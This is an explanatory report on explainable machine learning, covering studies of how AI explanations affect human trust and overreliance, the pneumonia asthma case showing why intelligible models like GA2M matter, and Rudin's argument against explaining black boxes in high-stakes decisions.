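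Poor explanations can make a system look worse than it is. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. People can probably recognize a poor explanation more easily when it highlights a patch of background than when it is a fluent but empty sentence. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that people reported nearly as much trust in wrong answers with misleading explanations as in right answers with sound ones.

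Eiband and colleagues suggested that researchers compare real explanations with placebo ones as well as with none. Without the placebo comparison, researchers cannot tell whether trust rose because of an explanation's content or just because one was given.

### What explanations add to decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles, all of which measured how often people chose correctly in a classification task. Haag left out studies in which the same person worked with several kinds of support, because practice could affect the results, as it may have done with the eggs.

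The effects below are in standard deviations. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is a gain of about one point.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
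| The same, in studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| The same, in studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| The same, without the high-risk studies | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

People did much better with an explained AI than with no help, but most of that gain came from the AI's advice, and adding explanations made little difference. An earlier meta-analysis of only nine articles, by Schemmer and colleagues in 2022, found a similarly small effect that was not statistically significant.

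Even the small gain is uncertain. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as poorly reporting how people were assigned to groups or excluding participants afterwards. Studies at higher risk reported larger gains from explanations, and the difference between the three risk levels was statistically significant (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the average effect was no longer significant. However, only four of the 33 studies were at high risk, and when the comparison was with people who had no help, the low-risk studies reported the larger gains. Haag also gives a p-value of 0.02 for the studies rated as having some concerns, which is inconsistent with their confidence interval because it includes zero.

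Haag found no sign of publication bias, this time with a statistical test. The results for explained against unexplained advice also varied less than those for trust. About half of the variation was more than chance would produce. Removing five unusual results cut that share to 15% but left the average effect at about 0.10, so the small average is not just the product of a few large successes and failures.

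The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.49). Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19), example-based explanations 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) and counterfactuals −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21). The last two intervals are wide enough to include a meaningful gain or loss, so the type may still matter. Haag suggests that an explanation's effect depends on how well it fits the task, and that the same type may suit one task and not another.

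The meta-analysis covers only accuracy, and explanations may have other benefits, such as saving time or helping people learn. In some of the studies, the group without explanations still saw the AI's confidence, which left less for the explanations to add.

### Following the AI when it is right and when it is wrong

An average effect near zero could mean that people ignore explanations, or that explanations help in some cases and do harm in others. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found evidence for the second possibility in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, one of LIME's inventors, was a co-author.

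Bansal and colleagues had noticed that in earlier experiments reporting benefits from explanations, the AI was much more accurate than people. In one on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. With such a gap, people can improve just by deferring to the AI more often, as in the invented example of 100 cases. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks and examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. On the reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time, and participants earned extra money for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by always following the AI.

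Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually the text with the words LIME had picked out as most influential highlighted. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. Those who also saw LIME's highlights were right 88% of the time. The explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either.

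On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations that highlighted or argued for the AI's answer led people to accept it more often. Their accuracy therefore rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

Even an explanation that accurately shows why a model made a mistake can make the mistake more convincing. One review in the study opened with praise and ended negatively, and the AI wrongly called it positive. Highlighting the praise accurately shows why the AI chose "positive", but it also encourages the reader to stop before the complaint.

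The confidence score was also hard to improve on, because it already gave people a good idea of which answers to check. When the researchers split each set of 50 reviews in half by the AI's confidence, the less confident half contained seven of the AI's eight mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues tried to make the explanations less one-sided by highlighting evidence for both answers, either every time or only when the AI was unsure. Showing both sides when the AI was unsure made people less likely to agree with it in those cases but did not significantly improve their decisions. Explanations written by one of the researchers did no better than LIME's, although participants liked them more. For beer reviews, 53% found the researcher's explanations useful, compared with 38% for LIME's.

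The book reviews were an exception, because highlighting the evidence for the AI's answer raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. People could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes in that task, and participants learned after every review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people who saw obvious mistakes learned to rely on the AI less. One participant reported giving up on its advice after two wrong answers.

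The researchers asked participants how they had used the AI. In the answers they analysed, 138 participants mentioned the explanations, but only 17 said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning. Others had used the highlights to read faster.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

If people rarely examine explanations, a designer could try to make them think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to reason about it. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose.

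In the study, 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right for 75% of the meals. It explained its advice by listing the ingredients it had recognised and giving the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each suggested replacement.

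In the ordinary designs, the advice and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. The first two rows of the table show how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Explanations with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
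| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people with ordinary explanations did far worse than people with no AI, and forcing recovered almost half of that loss. But forcing made no real difference overall, so people must have lost some of the benefit of good advice. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and 67% with forcing. That drop is small, but the AI was right for three times as many meals as it was wrong.

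Forcing therefore makes more sense when following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice. However, the experiment cannot show that explanations caused the overreliance, because no group saw the AI's advice without explanations.

The study gives direct evidence that greater trust does not always lead to better decisions. People who said they trusted the AI more were more likely to follow it when it wrongly identified the ingredient to remove, but not significantly more likely to follow it when it was right. They also tended to make better decisions when the AI was wrong if they found the task harder. A designer who chose between these versions by asking users which they trusted or preferred would tend to pick the ones that led to more mistakes.

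Forcing may not help everyone equally. The researchers measured need for cognition, a personality trait meaning how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct decisions (the right ingredient to remove and a right replacement) from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this trait. Among those who scored low, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant. But both groups got much better at picking the ingredient to remove, so the evidence that forcing helps some people less is fairly weak.

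### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often reasonable because checking an AI's answer takes effort. People weigh that effort against what they gain from getting the answer right, so an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough.

A simple formula shows the idea. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability *p*, avoiding a mistake is worth *b*, and checking takes effort worth *c*. If checking always catches a mistake, it is worthwhile when

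p × b > c

In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, the AI was wrong 16% of the time and each correct answer paid five cents, so checking one answer was worth at most 0.8 cents, not counting bonuses for high overall accuracy. Many people would not read a whole review carefully for that. An explanation can help by making answers easier to check. But if it also makes the AI seem more reliable, people will underestimate how often it is wrong and check less.

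Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 people who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Mazes suit this test because a route can be hard to find but easy to check once someone points it out. On easy mazes, people followed wrong answers about as often with explanations as without them, as in most earlier research. On harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, especially when they were easier to understand. People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer paid more. In a final experiment, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations for hard mazes and on explanations that were easy to follow.

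This gives defenders of explanations a good reply to the disappointing averages. Many experiments used tasks in which the explanation could not reveal a mistake, or in which checking it took as much work as doing the task alone. For example, if an AI wrongly labels a mostly negative review as positive and highlights the praise in it, the highlighted words really are positive, and the reader has to read the rest to find the mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues give reading comprehension as an example of the second problem, because checking a written explanation of an answer still requires reading the passage. A null result from such tasks is weak evidence about explanations that make mistakes easy to see.

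People can miss an AI's mistake even when its explanation contains the evidence. In Buçinca and colleagues' study of meals, the AI went wrong by failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so that ingredient was missing from the list in its explanation. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed, yet people with ordinary explanations picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time. The effort of checking can explain this too, because comparing the list with the photograph is about as hard as finding the ingredient unaided.

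The maze results may not apply to many of the decisions people want explained. Someone can confirm that a route through a maze reaches the exit by following it. A judge who reads why an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend cannot check the prediction this way, because the event has not happened yet.

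## How did an intelligible model expose a dangerous pattern in pneumonia data?

People who cannot check a prediction when they receive it may still be able to check the model before anyone uses it, if they can read its structure. In the best-known example, a pneumonia project in the 1990s, researchers gave up their most accurate model after a readable one revealed a pattern that could have endangered patients.

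### Deciding who could be treated at home

The Cost-Effective Health-Care project brought together doctors and computer scientists from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. Treating pneumonia in hospital cost many times more than treating it at home, so the team wanted a model to identify patients who could safely be treated at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) described one candidate in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. They used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 US hospitals with pneumonia in 1987 and 1988. They trained the model on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on the other 4,352, of whom 451 had died.

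The model was a set of if-then rules. One rule predicted low risk if the patient was under 23 and the oxygen pressure in their blood was above 47.5. Another predicted high risk if the patient's systolic blood pressure was below 60. One program searched the training data for rules, and a second selected which to keep. If a patient matched rules with conflicting predictions, the model used the prediction whose rules had the greater total strength. It classified patients who matched no rule as high risk.

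Accuracy was a poor guide to which rules to keep. The most accurate version was right for 89.9% of the test patients, but it classed almost everyone as low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. The researchers therefore set the second program to count a death among "low-risk" patients as a much worse error than a survivor among "high-risk" ones. When they counted such a death as 30 times worse, the program classed 35% of patients as low risk, and 99% of those survived, the level the project's doctors wanted. This version's accuracy was only 44.6%.

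### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project's rule-learning program found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The project became widely known for this rule through Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project and later moved to Microsoft Research. The rule does not appear in the paper discussed above or in the project's comparison of eight methods, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997).

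Doctors consider asthma a serious danger for someone with pneumonia, so the team asked the project's doctors about the rule. They thought it probably reflected a real pattern. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia at once, often straight to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. This explanation is very plausible, but it was the doctors' judgement, and neither account gives figures for how quickly or intensively hospitals treated these patients.

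The rule described the patients in the data accurately but was a bad basis for deciding whom to admit. Asthmatic patients did well because they were in hospital, and doctors relying on a model that classed them as low risk might have sent them home. The researchers knew that their data covered only hospital patients. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that using the models to decide admissions meant assuming that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They suggested that the ideal data would come from randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, but that this would be unethical. The assumption about risk at home fails for asthma because the recorded outcomes already include the effect of hospital treatment, which is a form of confounding.

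Testing the model on patients held back from training would not have revealed the problem. The asthmatic patients in the test data had received the same care as those in the training data, so a model that classified them as low risk would usually have been right. The newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" also passed its standard test because the test data contained the same misleading pattern as the training data.

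### Giving up the most accurate model

The project's researchers compared some of their models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A risk model gives each patient a score, and the hospital admits patients who score above a chosen cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more of the patients who would die but also admits more who would survive. The ROC curve plots the share of dying patients who are caught against the share of survivors who are admitted, for every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

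For example, suppose a model gives scores of 0.30 and 0.12 to two patients who died, and 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 to three who survived. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived, and the one who died has the higher score in five of them. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

Caruana and colleagues report that on one of the project's datasets, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. These figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). That study used a separate set of 2,287 patients, including some treated at home, and predicted severe complications and certain intensive care admissions as well as deaths.

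The comparison understates how well logistic regression usually performed. It scored about 0.83 when the researchers trained it on 800 or 1,200 patients but 0.77 when they used all 1,601, perhaps because of how they selected its variables. The rule learner scored 0.85, not significantly lower than the network. On the larger dataset of 14,199 patients, the network scored only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression.

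Even so, small gains in accuracy can be valuable. Cooper and colleagues calculated in 2005 that following the network's advice would have reduced admissions among their test patients from 59% to 43%. They estimated that a reduction of that size across US emergency departments would save about $1.5 billion a year in 1994 dollars. Of the 394 patients whom the network would have treated at home, only five had a bad outcome. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and the calculation assumes that they would have done as well at home. If the network would have sent home an asthmatic patient whom intensive care had saved, the calculation would have counted that as a success.

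The team decided that the network was too risky to use on patients. They could have dealt with asthma, for example by removing asthmatic patients from the training data or leaving out the asthma feature, but nobody could tell what else the network had learned. As a hypothetical example, Caruana and colleagues suggest that if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The version in the 2005 paper averaged ten networks with 15,104 weights each, so reading the weights would not have helped.

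The researchers inferred that the network had learned the asthma pattern because the rule learner had, though nobody reports having found the error in the network. The inference was reasonable, since the pattern was in the data and the network was good at finding patterns. They could have tested it by changing "asthma" from yes to no in many records and checking whether the predicted risk went up. But the team was more worried about patterns it had not thought to test for.

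The pneumonia project went ahead with logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma. Because the model was intelligible, anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and correct the error by changing the weight to zero or a positive number.

### A model made of curves

Logistic regression is easy to read partly because it is rigid. With only one weight for body temperature, each extra degree must change the risk score by the same amount, although very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous. Statisticians in the 1980s developed the generalized additive model (GAM), which replaces each weight with a curve. The GA2M adds a limited number of terms for pairs of features. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, it has the form

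log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here *p* is the predicted probability of death. The left-hand side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving. β₀ is a baseline that is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve that turns one feature, such as age, into a number of points to add or subtract, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map that does the same for a pair of features. The model adds up the points to get a total score *s*, then converts it to a probability:

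p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A person can therefore read the whole model from its curves and heat maps, and the points shown for each patient are the ones the model actually uses to calculate its prediction.

In *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012), Lou, Caruana and Gehrke compared ways of drawing the curves and got the best results from boosting with small decision trees. The procedure starts with every curve flat at zero. It takes the first feature and, using that feature alone, fits a tree with only two to four end points to the model's current errors. Such a tree might give patients over 66 a slightly higher score than everyone else. The procedure adds this small step to the feature's curve, then moves on to the next feature, cycling through all of them repeatedly. After hundreds of rounds, the steps add up to a detailed curve for each feature. Because each tree uses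 only one feature, the features' effects stay separate. *InterpretML* (2019) explains that later software also shrinks each step to keep the order of the features from mattering.

The pairs are added after the single-feature curves are finished. With 46 features there are 1,035 possible pairs, and most are not worth including. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) introduced FAST, a quick way to rank the pairs using the errors that remain after the curves are fitted. For each pair, FAST cuts each feature once, dividing the patients into four groups, such as younger and older patients with and without cancer. It predicts the average remaining error in each group and tries different cuts to find how much this can reduce the total error. The pairs that reduce it most go into the model, each as a heat map fitted to the remaining errors.

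One small heat map can exactly represent the model that needed both "Posting" and "God", which LIME's weighted sum could not do. A GA2M cannot represent an effect that depends on three features at once, but this often makes little difference to accuracy. On ten datasets from outside medicine, adding pairs of features to models with only single-feature curves reduced their average error by 16% for numerical predictions and 19% for classification. Random forests, which can combine any number of features, had average errors 17% and 21% lower than the single-feature models. The gap was larger on some tasks, such as one that involved recognising letters, where the GA2M was wrong 8.6% of the time and the random forest 6.2%.

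FAST can choose the wrong pairs, especially when features are correlated or there are few examples relative to the number of possible pairs. In tests on artificial data with 100 features, it needed about a million examples to rank the true pairs reasonably well. Those tests were deliberately hard, but a heat map in a model trained on 9,847 patients is still weak evidence that two features interact.

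The graphs also need a convention for dividing effects between curves and heat maps. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, points out that part of a feature's curve can be moved into a heat map without changing any prediction. For example, the age curve could look flat while a heat map of age and cancer contained the whole effect of age. GA2M fits the curves first, so the heat maps contain only the effects that the curves don't capture.

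Finally, the procedure subtracts each term's average over the training patients, so that each curve or heat map averages zero. It then sets the baseline so that the average predicted risk equals the actual death rate. A positive score therefore means higher risk than average for that feature, and a negative score means lower risk. A user can also delete a term without pushing everyone's predictions up or down. Researchers still use this kind of model under the name Explainable Boosting Machine, for example in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026).

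### What the curves showed

Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on the 14,199 pneumonia patients from the 1990s project, using 46 features per patient and the same split into training and test data. About 11% of the patients had died. The final model had 56 terms, one for each of the 46 features and ten for pairs of features.

| Model | AUC on pneumonia deaths |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 |
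| Random forest | 0.8460 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8493 |
| GAM, without pairs | 0.8542 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 |

The differences are small, but there was no sign that making the model readable had reduced its accuracy. Most of its advantage over logistic regression seems to have come from the shape of the curves. Doctors had divided age, temperature and other measurements into ranges by hand for the logistic regression. When the researchers gave the GA2M those same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

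The model gave asthma a negative score, as the rule learner had twenty years earlier. It also gave negative scores to chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier and more intensive care, but they recommended further investigation before anyone changed the terms. Caruana later listed heart disease as another example. He says that the rule learner had not found the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, and believes the neural network had. If so, the team was right to worry about what else the network had learned. His account also means that reading the rules had given the team only a partial view of the data, since a readable model shows only the patterns it has learned.

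Other curves also had odd features. The heart-rate curve had a gap because the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. The database had coded both normal and unmeasured rates as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero. The age curve was flat up to 50, rose steeply from about 66 and had a small jump at 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the jump, through changes in activity or health insurance. The curve also fell after 100, probably, they thought, because there were so few patients that old. They could judge this partly from error bars, which they made by training the model on 100 random resamples of the data and measuring how much each curve varied.

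These examples show what experts can find in such a model, but these experts had developed it and already knew about asthma. The study did not test whether other doctors would notice the patterns or trust the model appropriately.

### One patient, before and after an edit

Log-odds are unfamiliar to most people, so the example below uses one patient's scores. The age and fever scores come from the pneumonia model, but the asthma scores of −0.3 and +0.3 are illustrative because the paper shows the asthma score only on a small graph. All other terms are assumed to be zero.

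| Step | Points added | Total log-odds | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | −2.197 | 10% |
| Aged 86 | +0.35 | −1.847 | 13.6% |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 | −0.847 | 30% |
| Asthma, as learned (illustrative) | −0.30 | −1.147 | 24% |
| Asthma, after editing (illustrative) | +0.30 | −0.547 | 37% |

A 10% risk means one death for every nine survivors, so the odds are 1/9, and the natural logarithm of 1/9 is −2.197. Age and fever bring the total to −0.847, which converts to 1 / (1 + e^0.847), or 30%. The last two rows are alternatives, each starting from that 30%. With the learned score, asthma lowers the patient's predicted risk to 24%. An expert can redraw the asthma term, which raises the prediction to 37%, or delete it, which leaves the prediction at 30%.

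Adding 0.6 points always multiplies the odds by about 1.8, but the same edit changes the probability by different amounts for different patients. For a 40-year-old without a fever, whose age score is −0.27, it raises the risk from about 6% to 10%. If the hospital's cut-off for admission lay between those two figures, the edit would change whether this patient was admitted.

Editing the model is easy because each term is separate, but choosing the new value is harder. The data cannot show how dangerous pneumonia would be for asthmatic patients without prompt treatment, so the expert has to use other knowledge to set the value. The edited model would also probably do slightly worse on the project's test data, in which asthmatic patients died less often, so anyone who judged the edit by AUC alone might undo it.

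Caruana advises against removing asthma from the data and retraining the model, probably because other features are correlated with asthma. For example, the dataset also records wheezing, and a model trained without asthma could give wheezing a lower score instead, which would hide the same pattern in a different feature. Keeping asthma in the model makes the pattern visible in the asthma score, although the scores for wheezing or chronic lung disease may still contain part of it.

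Whether the asthma term needs editing depends on what the model is used for, which a test score cannot show. Caruana notes that an insurer setting money aside for future care would want the unedited model, because asthmatic patients with pneumonia are more likely to survive under current treatment. The hospital needs the edited version because its decision could take that treatment away.

### Thousands of curves

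Caruana and colleagues also used the GA2M on a much larger dataset to predict which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days of going home. They trained it on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012, with 3,956 features each, and tested it on 100,823 patients from 2013. About 9% of patients were readmitted. The GA2M had an AUC of 0.7833, almost the same as boosted trees at 0.7835 and higher than logistic regression at 0.7523.

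This model had more than 4,000 terms, too many to read through, so the researchers explained individual predictions by sorting the terms by how many points each added. One patient had a 93% predicted risk of readmission. The top four terms were counts of hospital stays (40 in all, including 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and four in the past three months). The next two were large amounts of amoxicillin, an antibiotic, and verapamil, a heart drug. A doctor might conclude that this patient had heart disease and an infection that was not responding to treatment. The researchers stress that the doctor has to supply that reasoning, because the model contains only associations. It does not show that stopping the amoxicillin would keep the patient out of hospital.

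For another high-risk patient, the six leading terms were all for drugs, including several used in chemotherapy. Together they added about 1.54 points, which multiplies the odds of readmission by more than four. No term added more than 0.07 points for a patient with a typical risk of 8.7%.

Such a list is exact but leaves a lot out. The first patient's six terms add up to 1.49 points, only about 30% of the 4.95 or so needed to get from the average risk of 9% to 93%. The rest is spread over terms that the doctor does not see.

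It would also be much harder to find a pattern like the asthma one in this model. In the pneumonia model, someone could look through all 56 graphs and notice the one that made no medical sense. For larger models, Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by importance, for example by how much the AUC falls without each term or by the most points it can add or subtract for any patient. A term that affects only a small group of patients could rank low on the first measure and, if its score was modest, on the second as well. Listing the terms that most raise a patient's risk would not help either, because a dangerous term like asthma lowers the predicted risk and would be at the bottom.

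## Is an intelligible model safer to rely on than an explained black box?

The pneumonia team gave up its most accurate model because nobody could interpret it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that, as a general rule, people should use intelligible models for decisions with serious consequences, such as those about bail or medical treatment. She thinks that adding explanations to a black box is a poor substitute, and that switching to an intelligible model usually loses little or no accuracy.

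### The explanation as a second model

Rudin's main argument is that a post-hoc explanation is a model too. If it matched the black box perfectly, people could use it instead of the black box. Since it doesn't, it must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user usually can't tell which cases those are.

Even an explanation that reproduces every output can misdescribe how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks COMPAS may well use only those two factors.

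COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). An intelligible model could also require a long questionnaire and have the same problem. Rudin's alternative is a short, readable set of rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant could check them in seconds.

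Cynthia Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an intelligible model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the intelligible alternatives are.

The argument is strongest against explanations that people use to justify accepting a particular output. It is weaker against explanations used to look for faults, because a partly wrong explanation can still suggest something to test, as LIME did with the word "Posting". Rudin seems to accept this. She says that even an explained black box would have exposed a neural network's reliance on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment.

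Some post-hoc explanations also don't have to imitate the model. If a bank says an applicant would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt, anyone with access to the model can check this by rerunning it with that change. Rudin replies that the smallest change that matters differs from person to person, and that such statements leave out relevant facts that aren't in the database.

### Flexibility, and what "interpretable" means

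Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argued for explaining black boxes in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016). If the explanation method works with any model, developers can use whichever model predicts best, replace it later without retraining its users, and compare two models in the same terms. Explanations can also use words or image patches, as LIME's do, even if the model itself doesn't.

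That last advantage matters most for text and images. An additive model of a photograph would need a curve for every pixel, and the brightness of one pixel is almost no help in judging whether the picture shows a dog. Rudin agrees that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision and that intelligibility is harder to define there. But she thinks developers can build some intelligibility into the network, for example by making it classify images according to their resemblance to known cases. She also doubts that the usual post-hoc heat maps explain much. In one of her examples, the heat map showing why a photograph might be a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the one showing why it might be a transverse flute.

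Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that people use "interpretable" for several different properties. A person might be able to work through the whole model, understand each of its parts, or understand only the procedure that trained it. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues use these three properties to classify methods in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026). They put decision trees under the first, and Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs), the current form of the GA2M, under the second. For example, a doctor can read any one of the hospital readmission model's 4,000-odd terms but could never work through them all.

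Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers mostly relied on "you'll know it when you see it" to judge interpretability. Rudin herself says that no definition of interpretability will suit every field. That is reasonable, but the lack of a shared definition would make her proposed ban hard to enforce, because a company selling a black box could always dispute whether the alternative was intelligible.

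### What intelligibility costs in accuracy

Until recently, most of the evidence supported Rudin on tabular data (data in rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet). Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets. Neither additive models nor neural networks were consistently better, though the networks tended to do better with more data and features. Billa and colleagues tested 16 intelligible methods on 216 datasets, and EBMs did best overall, but they included no black boxes, so they could not measure how much performance is lost by leaving them out.

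Newer black boxes have changed how intelligible models compare. A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on a huge number of tables. Given a new table, it uses the rows with known answers as examples and predicts the rest, with no further training. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) set up a public leaderboard that compares such models with older methods on 51 datasets. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, and a method rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of datasets. The figures below come from the November 2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026). The last column shows how much lower, on average, the error of the best method on each dataset was than the listed method's.

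| Method | Elo rating | Gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees), tuned | 1,336 | 18% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | 21% |
| Random forest, tuned | 1,138 | 23% |
| Linear or logistic regression, tuned | 949 | 35% |

By these ratings, boosted trees should beat an EBM on about 66% of datasets, and the foundation model should beat it on about 99%. Elo counts wins but ignores their size, which the last column measures. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.85, its error is 0.15, and cutting that error by 21% raises the AUC to about 0.88. The difference between an EBM and boosted trees would be much smaller. So Rudin's claim still roughly holds against the black boxes she was writing about, but no longer holds in general against the best ones.

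A hospital can't tell from this table how much accuracy it would lose by using an intelligible model, because the leaderboard leaves out datasets with fewer than 500 training examples, which are common in medicine, and the loss varies a lot from one dataset to another. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared EBMs without pairs of features to random forests. On one set of intensive care records, the random forest had an AUC of 0.860 and the EBM 0.834. On the pneumonia data, the EBM was slightly ahead, at 0.853 to 0.845.

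The leaderboard is also a reliable guide only if future cases resemble past ones. On data like the pneumonia records, a model could score higher just by better detecting which patients doctors had treated intensively.

Intelligible models also involve a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the heat maps for pairs of features in EBMs are often too irregular for anyone to interpret or check against what they know. BAM restricts each map to a simple smooth hump. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without feature pairs and approached the accuracy of GA2Ms.

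### Why deleting the asthma term is not enough

A doctor who reads the asthma score correctly learns that asthmatic patients in the data died less often, but not why. Caruana and colleagues warned against reading their curves as causes, and gave several explanations for a bump in a curve besides a real effect, including overfitting and correlation with an unmeasured variable. Their model also gave lower risk to patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Skipping the test doesn't protect patients, but doctors probably hadn't ordered it for those who looked healthy.

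Even after someone recognises that a pattern in a model is an effect of treatment, correcting it is harder than it looks. In the invented example below, 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, and the scores are log-odds relative to those patients.

| | Risk of death | Asthma score |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with prompt intensive care | 8% | −0.35 |
| Asthma, after setting the term to zero | 11% | 0 |
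| Asthma, sent home | 30% | +1.24 |

The model learns the value in the first row, because all the asthmatic patients in the data received intensive care. The hospital needs the value in the third row to decide whom to send home, but the data include no asthmatic patients who went without intensive care. Setting the asthma term to zero only makes the model treat asthmatic patients like everyone else, which moves its estimate less than a quarter of the way from the first row's value to the third's.

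If the wheezing score also contains part of the benefit of intensive care, every wheezing patient will still get a lower score after someone deletes the asthma term, even though that person may think the problem is solved.

### Equally accurate models, different curves

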